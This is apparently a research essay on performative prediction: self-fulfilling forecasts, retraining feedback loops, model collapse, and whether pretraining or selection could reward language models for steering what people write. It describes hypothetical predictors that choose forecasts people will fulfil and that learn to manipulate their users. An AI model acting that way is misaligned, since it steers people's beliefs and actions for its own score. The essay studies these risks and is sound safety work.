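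Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on stock prices and news articles. Its owners ask for the price of a stock a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model takes their reaction into account, it can forecast a decline that comes true because the owners sell. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model which reasoned like this and maximised accuracy would look for a forecast that makes its own outcome almost certain. Since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", they don't expect such outcomes to be good in general.

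People would refuse to act on a forecast that led to an obvious catastrophe. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this favours forecasts that look good to their readers, which is weaker protection if those readers are bad at judging distant futures. A forecast can also come true even though everyone dislikes the outcome. For example, if shareholders expect the share price to fall, each is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer it to rise.

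One remedy is to ask for a prediction that nobody will see. The owners could commit in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a particular result, and then ask the model what will happen in that case. The prediction would have no direct influence on the outcome. However, if other companies run similar models, those models may predict this one's output, and people will still act on what the other models predict. Another remedy is to ask only about the past, which no prediction can change. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about getting a model to ignore its own output, and think developers would probably have to make it predict a world without any powerful AI systems.

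This argument is about a hypothetical model, and it is meant to show a plausible way for training to generalise, not a likely one. A model that predicts the next word of an old newspaper article has no influence on that word to take into account. The argument applies more directly when people ask a model for forecasts and act on them.

### Settling at a forecast and choosing one

A system can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast because retraining stops there, which is performative stability, or because it picked that forecast for its accuracy. An example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, shows how much these can differ. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run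 is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true exactly, because the last term is then zero.

Suppose the newspaper's system only retrains, so that each new forecast equals the chance of a run that resulted from the previous forecast. If it starts at 50%, the next forecasts are 47.6% and 44.6%, and it eventually falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, it rises to 90%. The final forecast depends on the starting one, and no step in retraining compares 10% with 90% or checks which is easier to predict.

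A system that instead chose the forecast with the best expected score would pick 97%. Under logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models, that forecast has the lowest expected loss, about 0.252, compared with 0.325 at 10% and 90% and 0.673 at 60%. It would raise the chance of a run to about 94%, so it would still overstate the risk. If the system could choose only among forecasts that match the resulting chance of a run, 10% and 90% would tie for the best score, and 60% would be ruled out.

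Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from making it. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the gap was on average about as large as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, but only by making accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so changing its loss function would not be a general solution.

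Oesterheld and colleagues instead recommend holding the outcomes fixed while the system learns to predict them, then repeating the process. The system still settles on a self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't choose that forecast to serve any goal. Ordinary pretraining already works this way, since the text exists before training starts, which gives a reason to expect language models to settle in the same way. A model would choose self-fulfilling forecasts only if it generalised in the way Hubinger and colleagues fear.

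Predictions that settle on a stable value can still do harm. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead writes the new cheque for £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original amount doesn't affect either result.

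A system that learned by repeating the last gift would take a million rounds to bring the first donor's gift down to £0. If the donor instead gave 10% less than the prediction each time, the gift would fall to about £349,000 in ten rounds. No one would have intended this, but the donor's ordinary generosity would no longer determine the gift.

Armstrong thinks that real donors are rarely so sensitive to predictions, and that a forecast usually only slightly nudges events that were already finely balanced. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. For example, the owner of a profitable company may close it after hearing that next year's profit will be zero. Armstrong also fears that a predictor rewarded for accuracy in ordinary cases could gradually learn which forecasts lead people to fulfil them, and so gain experience in manipulating people. This can happen only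 if the predictor's score reflects people's reactions to its forecasts, as it does in an A/B test of a recommender but not in training on old text.

### Influence that accumulates across models

The donor responds only to the latest prediction, but text stays on the web after the model that wrote it is no longer in use. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) gives a mathematical framework for effects that build up in this way, in which the next distribution of data depends on both the new model and the present data. In one version, each new model changes a fraction δ of the data and leaves the rest as it was. If δ is 0.1, a model accounts for 10% of the data in the round after its release, 9% in the next and 8.1% in the one after that. In another version, some groups of people respond to the present model while others are still responding to older ones.

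They give an example in which the data are a single number d and the model θ predicts it. After each release, the next value is 1 + εd + εθ, and retraining sets θ to the latest value. If the data had no memory, the next value would be 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.4, the system settles at about 1.67 without memory and at 5 with it, three times as high, because the current value adds as much to the next one as the model does. With ε = 0.6, the system without memory still settles, at 2.5, as Perdomo and colleagues show for any ε below 1 in this case. The system with memory never settles, because each change is 1.2 times as large as the one before.

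In general, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε is less than 1/(1 + β/γ), where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss defined earlier. For squared error, this halves the influence that a system can have before retraining stops converging. They prove that it also works for a company to keep the same model in use until the data settle, and only then retrain. On the web, this would need every other developer to cooperate, since their models would keep changing the text in the meantime.

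Like the earlier theorem, these proofs don't cover neural networks, so they can't establish whether language models and the web will reach a stable state. But they show that a small effect per generation doesn't guarantee a small total effect.

Accumulated influence can also go undetected. Rodemann and colleagues use the same framework to show that a model's predictions can hold in a sample but fail in the wider population. Scraped text is a sample of what people think and say, and it may over-represent people who post a lot with a chatbot's help. A developer who tested a new model on such text would overestimate how well the model predicts everyone else.

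### When feedback amplifies a model's biases

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines how much a model's errors grow when its outputs become training data. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. In the paper's example, a model can't tell nurses from doctors in photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds of whom are nurses and one-third doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label will call them all nurses, so each round adds more false "nurse" labels. A model that draws its labels at random, in the proportions it learned, will call two-thirds of them nurses, which preserves the original proportion.

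Each round of training adds m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the model. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and this error doesn't grow with the dataset, the total drift from the original human data is at most δ(m + k)/m after any number of rounds. This limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of new examples and about 1.1δ if it labels 10%.

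Their experiments mostly fit this result.

- In image classification, half of the original pictures were of dogs. With the model labelling 80% of new pictures, the share that it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points in 90 rounds, and its overall accuracy improved.
- In a task with pictures of activities that people associate with women, about 70% of the labels were female, but the first model predicted female for 90%. After 16 rounds, later models predicted it for 97% when models labelled 80% of new pictures, and for 95% when they labelled half.
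- In text generation with GPT-2 small, an early language model, the result depended on how the model chose its words. When it drew them at random from the likelier options, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the theory allows for.

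The text experiment bears most directly on predictability, because the search made later training data more repetitive even though no score rewarded repetition. A chatbot's settings can place it between the two methods. Suppose people choose one word 60% of the time and another 40%, so the odds of the first are 1.5 to 1. If a chatbot's setting raises these odds to the power 1.43, they become about 1.8 to 1, and the chatbot writes the more common word 64% of the time. Each new model then learns from a mix of human and machine text. If half of the mix comes from the chatbot, the more common word's share of the mix settles at about 66%, and if 90% does, it settles at about 94%. The mix becomes easier to predict even though people's own writing has not changed.

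The guarantee assumes that people's own contributions don't change. In Taori and Hashimoto's set-up, the human labels and the pictures or prompts always come from the original distribution. They chose this restriction so they could test realistic systems. But Russell's claim is about changes in people, and if writers begin to imitate what they read, the m human examples will drift along with the machine's.

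Filtering out machine text has the same limitation. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers once marked their translation system's output so they could exclude it from later training data. This removes text that a model wrote, but not text that people wrote after reading a model's output. Kulveit and colleagues expect this influence on people's writing to be one of the ways models act on the world.

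Later research adds users' preferences to the loop. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites a result by Wang and colleagues from the same year that repeated retraining on synthetic text, combined with feedback from deployment, can systematically amplify a preference bias. Training on model output can damage quality as well as variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes degradation as inevitable when generations of models train only on synthetic data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that keeping the earlier data prevents degradation for well-behaved models but not for all.

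### Recommenders, chatbots and pretraining compared

The three kinds of system differ in how quickly their influence returns and in who gains from it.

| | Recommender | Chatbot trained on feedback | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns to predict | How a user will respond to an item | Which reply will get a good reaction | The next token in existing text |
| Time between updates | A day at LinkedIn | Hours at Cursor; two to three months between GPT-4o's major updates | About a year, as of 2023 |
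| Share of the data that the system influenced | Almost all, because it chose what users saw | All the reactions to its replies, which are only part of the training data | Unknown |
| Who selects among versions, and by what score | The company, by time spent, engagement or retention in live tests | The company, by automated tests and users' reactions in live tests | The company, by error on held-out text and tests of ability |
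| Whether the benefit returns to the same model | Yes, to an updated version with the same users | Mostly, for the same reason | Only to a successor, and to rivals as well |

The share of model output in pretraining data is unknown, partly because the synthetic content that increasingly saturates the internet is indistinguishable from real data, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). Companies often use more than one of these methods on the same model. When a model's influence returns through its conversations with users, it reaches only the company that holds those conversations.

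### The five premises applied to pretraining

Russell's claim requires that companies score the system on users' responses. Pretraining meets this premise only loosely, because it scores the model on how well it predicts text, and most of that text is not a response to the model. A user's reaction counts toward the score if the user posts it or if the company trains on the conversation.

It is more plausible that the system has lasting effects on people. The experiment on moral judgements showed that the effects of a short conversation can last, and a page that a model helped to write can stay online for years. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that models now change language by producing it themselves, and that small shifts can accumulate over training cycles, but it does not measure how people write.

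In principle, some states clearly do produce a better score. In the two-word example, the uncertainty about the next word falls from 0.97 bits at 60% to about 0.31 bits at 94%, and a good model's loss falls with it. Text that repeats itself, or that many people write in the same style, is also easier to predict. But a company would see the improvement only if it tested its models on recent text, because nothing a model does after its release can change its score on old held-out text.

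The premise about training fails for ordinary pretraining, because a model can't influence the text while it trains, and people read its output only after that stage is over. The company's choice among candidate models doesn't reward such influence either. If a company trains ten candidates for its next model on the same snapshot of the web and keeps the best, the previous model may have made that snapshot easier to predict, but it did so for all ten, so the comparison can't reward any of them for it. Only a comparison between generations would include the effect, and newer models usually differ from older ones in so many other ways that the effect would be hard to find.

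Live tests don't help here as they do with recommenders. If a company gives two groups of users different chatbots, the text that both groups publish ends up on the same web, and no one can attribute a change in the next snapshot of the web to one of the chatbots.

There is a little evidence for the last premise, that people have in fact moved, and it concerns their beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation and then absorb the reinforced beliefs, until a population converges on false ones. It claims to give the first real-world evidence that a loop between people and language models reinforces users' beliefs. If this is right, people's beliefs could become less varied, and their text perhaps easier to predict as a by-product, as reallyeli described for recommenders. That would not be evidence that any training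 process had favoured the change.

### Rivals that train on the same web

Even if a company did select models by how well they predicted the text that followed their release, it would gain little advantage over its rivals by influencing that text. Several developers train on largely the same public web, so if one company's chatbot made that text easier to predict, the other companies' next models would also have lower errors. This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, and no study has tested it on language models.

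This resembles context swapping, but the web's effect is weaker. In context swapping, a competitor receives the benefit of any steering, so a learner that steers ranks lower. On the web, every company benefits, including the one responsible, so steering leaves the ranking roughly unchanged unless it has some drawback for that company, which would lower its rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's habit of writing in stock phrases lowers the error of every developer's next model by 0.010, but makes the chatbot itself worse by the equivalent of 0.003. The company then has a net gain of 0.007 while its rivals gain 0.010, so selection by relative performance would remove the habit.

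Companies may not benefit equally. A model's successor could predict the model's style more easily than a rival's model could, particularly if the successor inherits the model's parameters. If the company gained 0.010 and its rivals only 0.006, the habit would be worth 0.001 to the company after subtracting the habit's penalty, and selection would slightly favour it. Context swapping had a similar weakness on the simulated news site, where it stopped working as the copies of the audience diverged. Developers' training data can also diverge, for example if they buy different archives or concentrate on different languages.

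The inference concerns selection across generations, so it doesn't rebut Hubinger and colleagues' argument. A model that chooses a self-fulfilling forecast benefits immediately from the accuracy of that forecast, so it makes no difference that rivals may also benefit.

### What would strengthen selection

Selection for steering would be stronger if the benefit stayed with the model that caused it. This is already true of conversation data, which rivals don't receive. Suppose a company gave every user a personal model, updated it continuously on that user's messages, and scored it on how well it predicted the next one. If the company tried thousands of variants and regularly copied those with the lowest error, the process would closely resemble population-based training. The population would be large and the intervals short, the conditions under which Krueger and colleagues' learners failed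 most often. A variant that made its user's messages more repetitive would score better, and its copies would do the same. This would be like the recommender case, except that the model would write its side of every exchange.

A single dominant developer would also keep more of the benefit, because its models would produce most of the machine text on the web and few rivals would share the gain. It would still need to compare models by their effects on later text. A company that published forecasts and promoted the models whose forecasts most often came true would be making such a comparison, even if it didn't think of the process as training.

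The effect of similarity between generations is less certain. If each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, a habit that helps with prediction can last long enough for selection to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a model might identify with its successors, in which case it could act for their benefit without any selection. But it would also need a reason to care how well they predict, and ordinary pretraining doesn't give it one.

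Researchers could test the inference about rivals with small language models and simulated writers who partly imitate what they read. In one version, each line of models would train on text from its own group of writers, and an outer loop would regularly replace the models that predict new text worst with copies of those that predict it best. In another, all the lines would train on the same pool of text. A control without an outer loop would show how much retraining alone narrows the text. If the inference is right, the text should narrow more than in the control when each line has its own writers, but not when all the lines share a pool. The writers' tendency to imitate would be an assumption, as it is in the recommender simulations, so the experiment could show how selection affects text given that tendency, but not how strong the tendency is in people.
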